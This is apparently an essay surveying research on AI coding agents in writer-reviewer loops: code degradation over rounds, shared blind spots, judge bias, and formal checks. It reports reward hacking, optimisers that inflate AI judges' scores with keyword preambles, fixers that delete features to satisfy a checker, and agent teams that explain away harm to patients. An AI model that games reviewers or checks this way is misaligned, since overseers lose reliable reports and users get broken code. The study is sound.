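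Around the same time, Sherman moved some of his agents from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, and the share of pull requests that the reviewer approved dropped by about half. He suspected the reviewer's limited view of the code. For security reasons, it could see only the diff, and it raised every concern that it couldn't rule out. A more careful model may find more such concerns in the same diff, though he did not test this. The worker could check the concerns against the full code, but when one was wrong, it either tried to fix something anyway or gave up on the task.

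Sherman left the reviewer's access as it was and changed the worker's instructions. He told the worker that the reviewer had seen only the diff, and let the worker dismiss, fix or escalate each point individually. To dismiss a point, the worker had to check the code and report what it found, and failing to confirm the concern was not enough. The reviewer could read the answer and object to it. With the same model, the loop now ends in approval more often, and many of his projects then merge the change automatically. He does not report how many of the dismissed concerns were real.

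## What happens to the code over many rounds

Most experiments on fixers cover one or two revisions, but a loop left running overnight can make dozens. A few research groups have followed the same programs through as many as eleven revisions and measured every version. In most of these studies, a single model repeatedly revised its own output, with no reviewer to identify problems or report that there were none.

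### Settling, almost

The code came closest to settling in *From Restructuring to Stabilization* by Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026). They had GPT-5.1 refactor 230 Java files, which means restructuring the code without changing what it does. The files were 50 to 200 lines long and came from a public collection of textbook algorithms that already follows good practice. The researchers also made two degraded copies of each file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments.

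GPT-5.1 rewrote every copy five times under each of three prompts, producing 10,350 new versions. The general prompt was "Refactor this code for improved readability." The other two also emphasized either naming or comments. Each request contained only the current version, so the model had no record of its earlier choices.

The researchers' software matched the lines of two versions and sorted the differences into types, such as renamings, changed comments and changes to the logic. It compared each version with all the earlier ones, because comparing only neighbouring versions would miss a cycle.

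With the general prompt and the original files, edits affected 55 percent of lines in the first round, then 24, 14, 11 and 8 percent. The second round changed less than half as much as the first, but the decline then slowed, and the fifth changed about three quarters as much as the fourth. If the edits kept shrinking by a quarter each round, a 100-line file would need eight more rounds before the average edit fell below one line, so a harness that stops only when a file is unchanged could run for a long time.

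The degraded copies settled almost as well, with about 90 percent of their lines unchanged in the fifth round. Peitek and colleagues conclude that the model has an internal standard of readable code and revises code towards it from different starting points. The structure of the files supports this. All three kinds of copy grew from about three methods (named blocks of code) to about six, and from fewer than 60 lines of code to roughly 73.

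The wording of the code supports it less well. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the original and the comment-free copies fell from 0.98 to 0.87, while for the other two pairs it rose only from 0.85 to about 0.87. Although all three scores ended close together, the texts hardly converged. Each copy seems to have settled near its own version, so the final code still depends on the starting code.

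The edits also did a little damage. For the 154 files with usable tests, the share of tests passed fell by less than one percentage point per round, excluding failures over superficial changes such as the wording of an error message. The real failures were mostly in edge cases such as empty input, and later rounds sometimes fixed them. The loss is small, but these files needed no repairs, and the study did not measure whether the new versions were easier to read.

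### Names that swing back

When the prompt emphasised naming, renaming affected about 20 percent of the lines in the original files per round, even in the late rounds, compared with an average of 5 percent under the general prompt. In the comment-free copies the average was 30 percent. The rest of the code barely changed, and the number of methods stayed nearly constant.

A variable might reasonably be called `total`, `sum` or `amount`. If a model is given code that uses `total` and asked to improve the naming, it may switch to `sum`. In the next round it is given only `sum`, and `total` is again one of the most likely alternatives. Peitek and colleagues give essentially this explanation, that the model has a small set of plausible names and, without a record of earlier rounds, returns to familiar ones.

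It is less clear how much of the renaming cycled between the same names and how much moved on to new ones. Under the naming prompt, later versions of the original files grew steadily more alike, while the comment-free copies showed no regular pattern. The clearest sign of alternation, where a version resembles the one from two rounds earlier more than the one just before it, appeared in the degraded copies under the prompt about comments. These results are averages over 230 files, which can hide cycles in individual files. The software also counted a renaming at every place the name occurred, so switching one common name back and forth produces a high count.

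A reviewer that asks for clearer names could cause the same back-and-forth, because no test can show that `sum` is better than `total`. Giving the fixer a list of names it has already tried might stop this. The researchers suggest studying whether memory of earlier versions has this effect, but did not test it.

### Twelve requests for something better

Vaguer instructions had much worse results in *Another Turn, Better Output?* by Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025). Four models each solved 50 short data-analysis problems in Python and then revised their solutions eleven times, for twelve turns total. Three of the prompts were vague, telling the model to "improve" the code, "make it better" or "refine" it. Two were specific, telling it to maximize execution speed or readability.

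The strong models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-20B, had their highest pass rates on the first turn. Under one prompt, 90 percent of Claude's first answers passed the tests. By the fourth turn, both models' pass rates had often fallen to nearly zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B started lower and also got worse. Javaji and colleagues conclude that if the code isn't correct within the first three or four turns, further vague requests are very unlikely to fix it.

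The design probably accounts for part of the collapse. From the second turn on, the model was given its previous answer and the instruction to improve it, but not the original problem. Without the problem, the model can rename a result or wrap the solution in a new function, and the tests may then fail even though the calculation is still right. In one of Llama's runs, on a problem about chart labels, the fifth version failed because it referred to a function that didn't exist, and the sixth because of an unclosed quotation mark. The next six versions all passed. A fixer that still has the task and can run the code should avoid many such failures.

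The loss of the original problem may be another reason the code grew longer. The table gives the average length as a multiple of the first version's length.

| Model and instruction | Turn 2 | Turn 4 | Turn 6 | Turn 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, "make it better" | 2.5 | 26 | 48 | 44 |
| Claude, "refine" | 1.6 | 11 | 35 | 44 |
| Claude, "improve" | 2.2 | 15 | 32 | 24 |
| Claude, readability | 1.4 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
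| Claude, speed | 1.2 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, "make it better" | 6.9 | 21 | 26 | 34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, speed | 3.2 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 |

Code from GPT-3.5 and Llama grew much less, to about four or five times its original length, when the models were told to improve it or make it better. The first solutions were short, so even one that grew by a factor of 44 was not enormous, but it was far longer than the problem required.

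In most of these runs, the code's growth slowed or stopped around the sixth turn, but that did not mean the code had settled, at least for Claude. On the twelfth turn of being told to make the code better, Claude was still producing mostly new text, and 63 percent of its two- and three-word sequences had not appeared earlier in the run. For Llama the figure was 14 percent, so its code was close to settling. The paper describes a near-total collapse in novelty even for the two models whose code grew most, but that description fits Llama much better than Claude.

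Specific instructions kept the two strong models' code to between 8 and 14 times its original length, but did not protect it from other damage. A precise goal can still push a model into absurd code if there is no point at which the goal has been met. Claude's 90 percent pass rate, which came under the speed prompt, collapsed like the others. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how well each solution's size suited the problem, and Claude's score under the speed prompt fell from 9.3 to 2.4 out of 10.

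### Security over ten rounds

The best-known study of this kind is *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* by Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025). They started with ten pieces of C and Java code that handled sensitive tasks such as storing passwords. Analysis tools and experts had found no vulnerabilities in any of them. GPT-4o then revised each piece ten times under each of four kinds of prompt, and the researchers checked the code after every round with analysis tools and by hand.

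The average number of vulnerabilities was 2.1 per program in the early rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three. The totals depended heavily on the prompt:

| What the prompt asked for | Vulnerabilities | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Better performance | 124 | 37 |
| Unspecified improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

One of the performance runs began with a safe function for allocating memory. In the first round GPT-4o removed a bounds check to make the function faster, and by the seventh it had written its own memory manager, which sometimes used memory after releasing it. In a run where GPT-4o was asked for unspecified improvements, it simplified a database query in the second round by removing the protection that keeps user input from being run as a command.

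Even the prompts to improve security made the code less secure over ten rounds. About a quarter of those revisions improved security by adding missing checks, mostly in the first three rounds. Later revisions offset these gains by introducing subtler faults, such as home-made encryption functions in place of standard ones.

The study's design makes a rise almost inevitable, because the initial code had no known vulnerabilities and the count could not fall. A program that started with several might have improved overall. New features also bring new risks, whether a person or an AI writes them. The paper's most quoted figure, a 37.6 percent increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, appears only in the abstract, and the results do not show how the researchers calculated it.

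*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 24 programs in Python and Java and the same four kinds of prompt. With GPT-4o, 43.7 percent of the runs ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. For three other models, the paper counted only vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. By that count, 10.5 percent of runs ended worse with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 percent with DeepSeek-V3.

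These figures don't count the same things as the GPT-4o figures, so they can't be used to work out how much safer the newer models are. Serious damage was not the usual outcome, though. On average, ten rounds added 0.13 serious vulnerabilities per program with GPT-5-Nano, removed 0.13 with DeepSeek-V3, and barely changed the number with Claude.

Claude Opus 4.5 read the code before and after revision, and in 42 to 53 percent of runs it found more reliability problems, such as unfinished functions, at the end. This result is uncertain, partly because a model's findings vary between readings of the same code. The published numbers also conflict. For DeepSeek-V3, the overall share of runs with more problems is 46.9 percent, but the share in each of the six task categories is at least 62.5 percent.

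Chen and colleagues also tested a loop in which GPT-5-Nano criticised the code before each rewrite. The share of runs that ended with more serious vulnerabilities was 11.5 percent with and without the criticism, but the total number of lines added and deleted was about a quarter higher with it. This is only one small model criticising itself, but it suggests that a critique step can increase editing without making the code safer. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports better results for refinement, which improved security overall in its tests but also introduced new weaknesses.

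### Rules that pass, fail and pass again

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studies models that received specific complaints instead of a general request. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote configuration files in Terraform, a language for describing cloud servers, networks and permissions. An ordinary program checked each file against security rules and returned the failures for the model to repair, for up to five rounds. The study covers 5,968 runs.

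The average share of rules passed rose from 73 percent at the start to 83 percent after three rounds, then stayed about level and slipped slightly in the fifth round. Earlier studies had reported the best score reached so far, which can never fall and so hides such losses.

In 13.8 percent of runs, a rule that had passed later failed. Many of these cases are ambiguous because one rule can apply to several parts of a file. For example, if a revision removes encryption from one of two encrypted storage areas, the rule fails for that area but still passes for the other. In 3.3 percent of runs, a rule went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere. This stricter count misses some real damage, so the true share of runs with a regression is probably between the two figures.

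About 37 percent of the regressions disappeared later in the run, usually in the next round. Agyekum and Santos also report that in 28.5 percent of runs, a rule went from pass to fail and back to pass, or from fail to pass and back to fail. They must have counted these reversals differently from regressions, because each reversal includes a pass followed by a failure, and only 13.8 percent of runs had a regression. The exact rate of reversals is therefore uncertain.

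The three rules that switched most often all concerned permissions. The researchers suspect that the models alternated between ways of writing permissions that each satisfied only some of the rules. If so, preventing a cycle takes more than precise and consistent complaints. The fixer also has to satisfy all the rules at once, and in this loop it was never told which ones the previous version had passed.

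Revisions that broke a rule changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. Harder tasks may cause both large edits and regressions, so smaller edits might not have prevented the regressions.

### Why the code grows

Additions are usually the safest way to answer a finding. Suppose a reviewer reports that a function for calculating averages fails on an empty list. The fixer can add two lines that return zero for an empty list, which resolves the finding and leaves every input that worked before still working. Adding a test is even safer because it doesn't change the program. Deleting the function might be a better repair if another part of the program already does the same job, but then the fixer has to find everything that depends on it.

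Deletion can also do damage that is hard to see. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model asked to simplify some code removed the function that validated user input. The security scanners reported nothing, because the remaining code matched none of their vulnerability patterns. In the readability study, GPT-5.1 readily deleted only comments, whose removal can't break a program.

This caution can't be the whole explanation. Some programs grew to 44 times their length even though there were no findings to address, so some models evidently add code whenever someone asks for an improvement. In the readability study, much of the growth came with splitting long methods into shorter ones, which programmers often recommend.

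*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) shows how additions accumulate with more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents built 36 programs in stages, working at each stage from a new specification and their own earlier code. In one run by Opus 4.7, a program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The agent had given each of seven command-line options its own pair of nearly identical branches, when one shared helper function could have handled them all.

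The researchers tracked two measures at every stage. The share of a program's complexity that sat in overly complex functions rose in 77 percent of runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5 percent. Because both are shares, a program doesn't score worse just for being longer. Complexity became more concentrated in 53 percent of the 473 open-source projects that the researchers used as a human comparison. The comparison is rough because the agents were adding whole features to young programs.

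Telling the agents to avoid redundant code and over-engineering made their initial code cleaner, but in most cases the code then deteriorated about as fast as it did without the instruction. GPT-5.4's code instead improved from the first stage to the last under that instruction.

Growth can also keep a review loop going. If an average fix adds g lines and the reviewer reports c findings per added line, the number of new findings per fix is

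```
R = g · c
```

If, for illustration, reviewers reported one finding per 50 new lines, a 20-line fix would lead to 0.4 new findings on average (R = 0.4), and a 60-line fix would lead to 1.2 (R = 1.2). Findings multiply when R is above 1, even if every finding is correct. In Shukla and colleagues' data, a 10 percent increase in code complexity was associated with 14 percent more vulnerabilities on average, and complexity still predicted the number of vulnerabilities after they controlled for the prompt and the round.

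### From one model to a writer and a reviewer

A model that has to improve its code every round can't decide that the work is finished, but a reviewer can report that it found no problems, so some of the small edits in GPT-5.1's fifth round might not happen in a loop with a reviewer. A reviewer that knows the task can also notice when the code no longer does what the task requires, which the models in the twelve-turn experiment had no way to check.

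These advantages disappear if the reviewer always finds something to report. Each finding becomes another request for improvement, and its wording matters. A comment that the error handling "could be more robust" resembles the vague prompts, under which Claude's code grew to between 24 and 44 times its original length. A comment that a function fails on an empty list has a clear end point and is more specific than any prompt in that experiment. Requirements the reviewer adds on its own are closer to Shukla and colleagues' requests for new features, which led to four times as many vulnerabilities as requests for better security.

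Another reason not to carry the numbers over directly is that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations behind the models teams use now. The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more relevant, but of these studies only *SlopCodeBench* used models from 2026, and it had no review step. Newer models probably break less code per edit, but they may not edit less. In informal trials with smaller OpenAI models, Peitek and colleagues saw the same early changes followed by near-stability, and the larger models made somewhat more changes in every round.

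## When writer and reviewer agree on something wrong

If the reviewer approves wrong code after two rounds, the loop looks like a success, so the failure is easier to miss than an expensive loop that runs all night.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how often capable reviewers approve bad code. The researchers collected 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the benchmark's own tests, but after applying stricter tests and rechecking every label, the researchers classed 55 as wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort. The models could run the code and write their own tests. Opus accepted 67 percent of the wrong patches at low effort and 45 percent at high effort, and no other setting had a lower rate.

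Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted 290 of 495 wrong patches (59 percent) and rejected 27 of 315 correct ones (9 percent). Shen and colleagues found that about 17 percent of the Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests fail the stricter tests. At that rate, if reviewers had these average error rates, about 11 percent of the patches they approved would be wrong. The real figure could be lower, because the stricter test may require something the task didn't specify for 32 of the 55 wrong patches. Without those 32, the study no longer shows that more effort helps.

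Some bad approvals are ordinary lapses that another review might correct. Others are harder to correct because the reviewer's errors are linked to the writer's. The two models may share blind spots, the reviewer may be influenced by who wrote the code or how the writer describes it, or the writer may gradually revise the code to satisfy the reviewer instead of the task.

### Shared blind spots

A writer and a reviewer from the same model family share their architecture, training data and reward signal. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that they therefore fail in the same places, so a second look adds little. For any two reviewers A and B,

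```
share missed by both = (share A misses) × (share of those that B also misses)
```

If the writer and reviewer each miss 40 percent of faults (an invented figure) and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 16 percent. If they always miss the same faults, together they still miss 40 percent, because the reviewer catches nothing the writer missed.

*When Does a Second Model Help?*, by Song Tae-Eun, measures how often two models miss the same errors. It uses 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), with 150 planted errors. A fresh session of Claude missed 94 of the errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed 65 of those 94 (69 percent), but only 21 of the 56 that Claude had found (38 percent). The two percentages would be about equal if the models' misses were unrelated, so even models from different companies can tend to miss the same errors.

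A writer and reviewer can make the same error without having learned the same misconception, because some errors are hard to see. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) compared many models on 27,842 shared test items. The median agreement between models, corrected for chance, was 0.498. After adjusting for item difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, or practically none. The models' failures also hardly clustered by developer. In a later panel of ten models, however, a small positive correlation between families remained.

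Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They studied over 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models that shared a developer or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. The two studies measure different things and neither is about code review, but both suggest that choosing a reviewer from a different company is a poor guarantee of independence.

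Difficulty can't explain every repeated miss, though. The developer paddo has models redo old changes from a production code base and grades each attempt with the original fix's tests. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction in four runs at four effort levels, and Claude Sonnet never did so in 80 runs. On another change, every model from every company failed. These are only a few cases, and the mistakes were in writing code rather than reviewing it. But a different reviewer ought to catch a fault that one model makes every time and another never makes.

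### Judging code by its author and its description

A reviewer may be too kind to code that resembles its own. Comparing raw scores can't establish this, because a strong model's own work may deserve higher marks, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out for AI judges in general. Researchers need an independent verdict to compare the scores with, and for code, tests can supply one. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) defines a bias coefficient:

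```
bias = average of (verdict − test result)
```

A judge's bias coefficient is the share of programs it approves minus the share that pass the tests. A judge that approves eight programs out of ten when six pass has a coefficient of 0.2. A model that favours its own work has a higher coefficient for its own programs than for other models'. A judge with a coefficient of zero can still be inaccurate, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out.

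Song's experiment offers little evidence that models favor their own code when reviewing it. On the code modules, Claude reviewing Claude's work in a fresh session had an F1 of 40.7 percent, compared with 37.2 percent for the best reviewer from another company. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are right. However, the errors were planted after the code was written, and a model could be good at finding planted errors in its own code but still miss the ones it makes naturally.

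What is in the reviewer's context seems to matter more. A second review pass in the session that produced the work scored an F1 of 21.7 percent over all the material, compared with 28.6 percent for a review in a fresh session. Of nine comparisons with the fresh session, only this one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Song warns that the records of these Claude sessions include no raw model output, so nobody can check them.

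Descriptions can also sway a judge while the code stays the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave AI judges two pieces of code, one better than the other, and added one cue at a time to the prompt. Some cues concerned authority or the length of the answer, and others presented one version as a refinement. Accuracy rose when the cue favoured the better version and fell sharply when it favoured the worse one. Even an irrelevant distraction lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy in comparing unit tests from 77 to 63 percent.

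Two of the judges were small Qwen models, and a judge is easier to sway when choosing between two versions than when approving or rejecting one. Still, a review loop naturally produces such cues, because every revision is presented as an improvement, often with a confident message about what the fixer repaired. Sherman requires his worker to check the code before dismissing a finding, which gives the reviewer better grounds for a decision than the worker's confidence, although the reviewer still has to recognise a bad argument.

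### Revising for the reviewer

*Reward hacking* means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. It usually comes up in training, where a model's parameters change in response to the score. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can also happen within a single conversation, without any training. Two other groups published related results at about the same time, but this paper was the first to compare an AI judge with human graders who used the same criteria.

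The task was to improve college application essays. In each run, one model acted as both author and judge, with a separate prompt for each role. The judge gave written feedback and marks from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and the essay overall. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. There were 23 essays and four settings for how much history each role received, which made 92 runs each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three human graders marked each version without seeing the others from the same run.

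With GPT-3.5, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the human ones, and by the last round the humans thought the essays were getting worse. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both saw continued improvement. The same model stayed close to the humans when it marked each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, so the inflation came from taking part in the exchange.

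The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when both saw three instead of one. It was no longer statistically significant when one saw more rounds than the other. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model with the same history come to misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4 showed a weaker effect, and the humans did find that its later essays improved. Both models are now very old, and essays, unlike code, can't be checked by running tests.

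Later experiments used tasks closer to coding. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The share of answers it approved rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. Judges from two other model families also accepted more wrong answers after the training, and a panel that required all three families to agree still passed 55 percent of the wrong answers.

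Zhou writes the gap between approval and correctness as

```
approved − correct = (1−A)·w − A·x
```

Here A is the share of answers that are correct, w the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and x the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap can never exceed 1−A, so a more accurate writer leaves less room for this failure. In an experiment on programming problems without the extra training, 30 percent of a small Qwen model's programs passed their tests. The same model, as judge, accepted 45 percent of the failing programs and about 58 percent of all the programs. Zhou also found the pattern when the judge chose among several candidates. A loop that revises until the reviewer approves selects in a similar way, because it discards every version the reviewer rejects.

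An optimiser can raise a judge's score without improving the work being judged. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote prompts and exploited the weight the judge gave to certain keywords. It wrapped every explanation in a standard preamble full of them, and the score rose although the explanations were no better. The same can happen when the score comes from a measurement rather than a model's opinion. In a study by researchers at Weco AI, reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026), agents repeatedly optimised code against a proxy measurement. The measurement improved without a gain on the real task in 73.8 percent of the runs that optimised graphics-processor code and 46.8 percent of those on algorithm problems.

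None of these is quite a loop of reviewer and fixer. The Weco agents were trying to raise a number, while a fixer usually tries to resolve a list of complaints. But the fixers in Wynter's experiment that deleted a feature to satisfy the checker did much the same thing, and a reviewer that checks only whether its own complaint was resolved could miss the deletion.

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the one it was given. This cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 72 to 1 percent, even though it could still see the other answer. Just telling it to recompute had not helped. The method doesn't carry over directly to code, because a program can be written correctly in many ways, so there is no single final answer to compare as there is in mathematics. A code reviewer could instead write down what the program should do for a few inputs before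 it reads the diff. I expect that would help, but the result for mathematics doesn't prove it.

### Claude and GPT-5.5 in both roles

The contest-problem experiment by Xiang and colleagues is the most direct comparison of same-model and cross-model review. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each served as both writer and reviewer, at high effort. The 116 problems came from LiveCodeBench, and all appeared after both models' training data ended. The table shows what remained wrong after review.

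| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before | Passed after | Faulty drafts still faulty | Correct drafts broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 (72%) | 104 (90%) | 7 | 5 | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 (72%) | 98 (84%) | 12 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91%) | 106 (91%) | 7 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 (91%) | 96 (83%) | 7 | 13 | $0.38 |

Both improvements to GPT-5.5's drafts are statistically significant, and the harm that GPT-5.5 did to Claude's drafts is just significant.

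Claude and GPT-5.5 each repaired three of Claude's ten faulty drafts. If shared blind spots were the main problem, GPT-5.5 should have repaired more of them than Claude did. Claude repaired five more of GPT-5.5's faulty drafts than GPT-5.5 did, but Claude is also the better programmer on these problems, so its advantage may have nothing to do with being a different model. Xiang and colleagues say their design can't separate the two explanations.

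They suspect that Claude had already caught most of what a reviewer could find, since it spent 86 seconds on a problem and GPT-5.5 spent only 38. From reading individual cases, they also had the impression that Claude tended to keep a draft's structure and repair one part, while GPT-5.5 tended to start again when unsure, but they didn't count how often either happened. At least one repair was trivial, since Claude only removed formatting marks that had kept the test system from reading the program.

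Claude without a reviewer was the cheapest good option. It passed 106 problems at $0.23 each, beating GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer and costing about half as much. A team that can choose its writer may gain more from that choice than from adding a reviewer, at least on short programs where the reviewer can't run anything.

### A second model after Claude's review

In October 2026, paddo published logs from real projects, where the reviewer can look at more than one short program. He collected 597 review reports by models other than Claude from five weeks of work. Of these, 51 covered changes that Claude had already passed, and 29 of those 51 found a serious bug. Claude checked the reported bugs and confirmed at least one in 45 of the 51 reviews.

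The faults in these examples matter in practice. Besides the refund and file-access bugs, the second models found a local control server that accepted commands without authentication, so any web page could stop the application. They also found a deployment check that passed when its source of passwords and keys was empty, which left old ones in use.

Claude discarded a quarter of the findings as wrong, but some of those may have been correct, because Claude was judging criticism of code it had already approved. A blind spot that made it miss a fault could also make it reject a true finding about that fault.

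The 51 reviews also found their 44 serious bugs across only about ten changes, one of them the large FameCake pull request, so they are far from 51 independent trials. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo, who calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark," only spot-checked them.

I think the most important thing missing is a comparison with a second review by Claude. Repeated reviews by one model also find new things, so some of the 29 might have turned up anyway. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) has the same gap and acknowledges it. Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex reviewed the same commit, and each reported faults that the other did not. But the two had different permissions and budgets, and nobody ran either model twice. In another experiment in that study, two runs with an identical design scored 15 and 20 out of 24, so chance alone can make a large difference.

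### Why mutual critique didn't fix agent teams

A reviewer can also approve its part of the work while nobody checks the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this with Claude models that built small programs either alone or as a team of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how to trade one off against the other.

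Teams put cost ahead of patients more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and small with two other models.

The researchers then added a review loop, in which a programmer had to revise each part until a reviewer approved it. They tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, and review by the manager, each with an ordinary review prompt and with one that told the reviewer to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six combinations reliably closed the gap. Neither did a group chat, though it helped somewhat with the two newest models.

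Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix the problem. Teams did all three less often. They also more often explained the harm away or left it to someone else, which Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility. Across all the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but the gap shrank to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours.

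The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to edit any file. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. Making one programmer responsible added 26 points on its own, and writing down the requirements added 15. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the combination was again the most reliable, but the differences were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained less of them.

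These teams failed at choosing between conflicting goals rather than at finding bugs, and every team consisted of copies of one Claude model. The result still fits a common weakness of review loops: the reviewer is responsible for the diff and the fixer for the findings, so neither may be responsible for a fault in how the parts work together. The remedy is also hard to reconcile with the advice to keep fixers from editing more than a finding requires. One solution is to give a single agent the wider authority and keep the others' roles narrow.

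In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight AI models from different families review 1,404 research papers, not code. After the models read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but did not agree more with those of human reviewers, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). The eight models' combined reviews still missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that people had raised. None of six remedies both restored independent judgment and improved the scores.

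### When a different model helps, and what it costs

A different model is most likely to help if it is at least as capable as the writer and reviews the code before seeing any other verdict. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two by Claude found 64. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 errors against 82 on the 145 errors available for that comparison, and the difference wasn't significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer rather than from mixing models.

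The drawback is more false findings. On Song's code modules, which had five planted errors each, GPT-5.4 found 40 percent of the errors, and 36 percent of its findings matched a planted error. Claude in a fresh session found 37 percent of the errors, and 47 percent of its findings matched. Per module, GPT-5.4 found about 2.0 errors and reported 3.6 unmatched findings, compared with 1.8 and 2.1 for Claude. Some unmatched findings may be real faults that nobody planted, but most of the extra findings would still make work for the fixer with little benefit.

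Some of these false findings are specific to reviewing work by another company's model. Song classified 187 of 1,995 unmatched findings from the outside reviewers as products of gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of them, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist, typically one specific to the model that had written the work. The classification relied on keywords, and nobody validated it. For example, if the writer calls a library function newer than the reviewer's training data and the reviewer reports that it doesn't exist, a fixer that accepts the finding will replace a working call with an outdated one. Looking up the function in the installed library would show whether it exists without relying on either model's training data.

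## Tests and evidence from outside the conversation

Looking up a function in the installed library settles a disagreement that two models could otherwise continue for many rounds. Compilers, tests and mathematical proofs can do the same for other claims, because their results don't depend on how convincing the review was. They can also lower the damage rate, but each of these checks covers only a narrow question.

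### What each check can settle

A reviewer might report that the function that should log users out after 30 minutes of inactivity logs them out after 29.

The weakest check is a compiler or type checker. A compiler translates code into a form the machine can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker reports mismatches, such as text passed to a function that expects a number. Both tools are fast and rarely wrong about what they report. A type checker would probably have listed all four broken calls in Wynter's experiment, where Haiku usually repaired only the one mentioned in the finding. Neither tool can detect the early logout, because 29 and 30 are both valid numbers.

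Existing tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test. Running them can show whether a user is still logged in after 29 and a half minutes only if one of them checks for that. Tests can also pass without checking anything. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, which repeated Jin and Chen's experiment, found that the released tests for the MBPP tasks defined their checks but never called them, so 252 buggy programs had passed. When the replication called the checks, none of them passed.

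A new test can target the reported fault. It could move a simulated clock forward by 29 and a half minutes and check that the user is still logged in, so it would fail if the finding is true. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes such a test as an executable counterexample. A failure proves that the fault exists, provided the test checks for the right behaviour. If the test passes, the fault may still appear with some other input.

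A formal proof covers every input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a system that dismisses a warning only after an analyser proves that the reported error can never occur. Otherwise, the warning stays open but unconfirmed. The analyser works on a generated stand-in for the program, and a faulty stand-in could make a real error look impossible. The system checks for such faults but can't rule them all out. A proof also can't show that a requirement is right, such as whether a limit should be 30 minutes.

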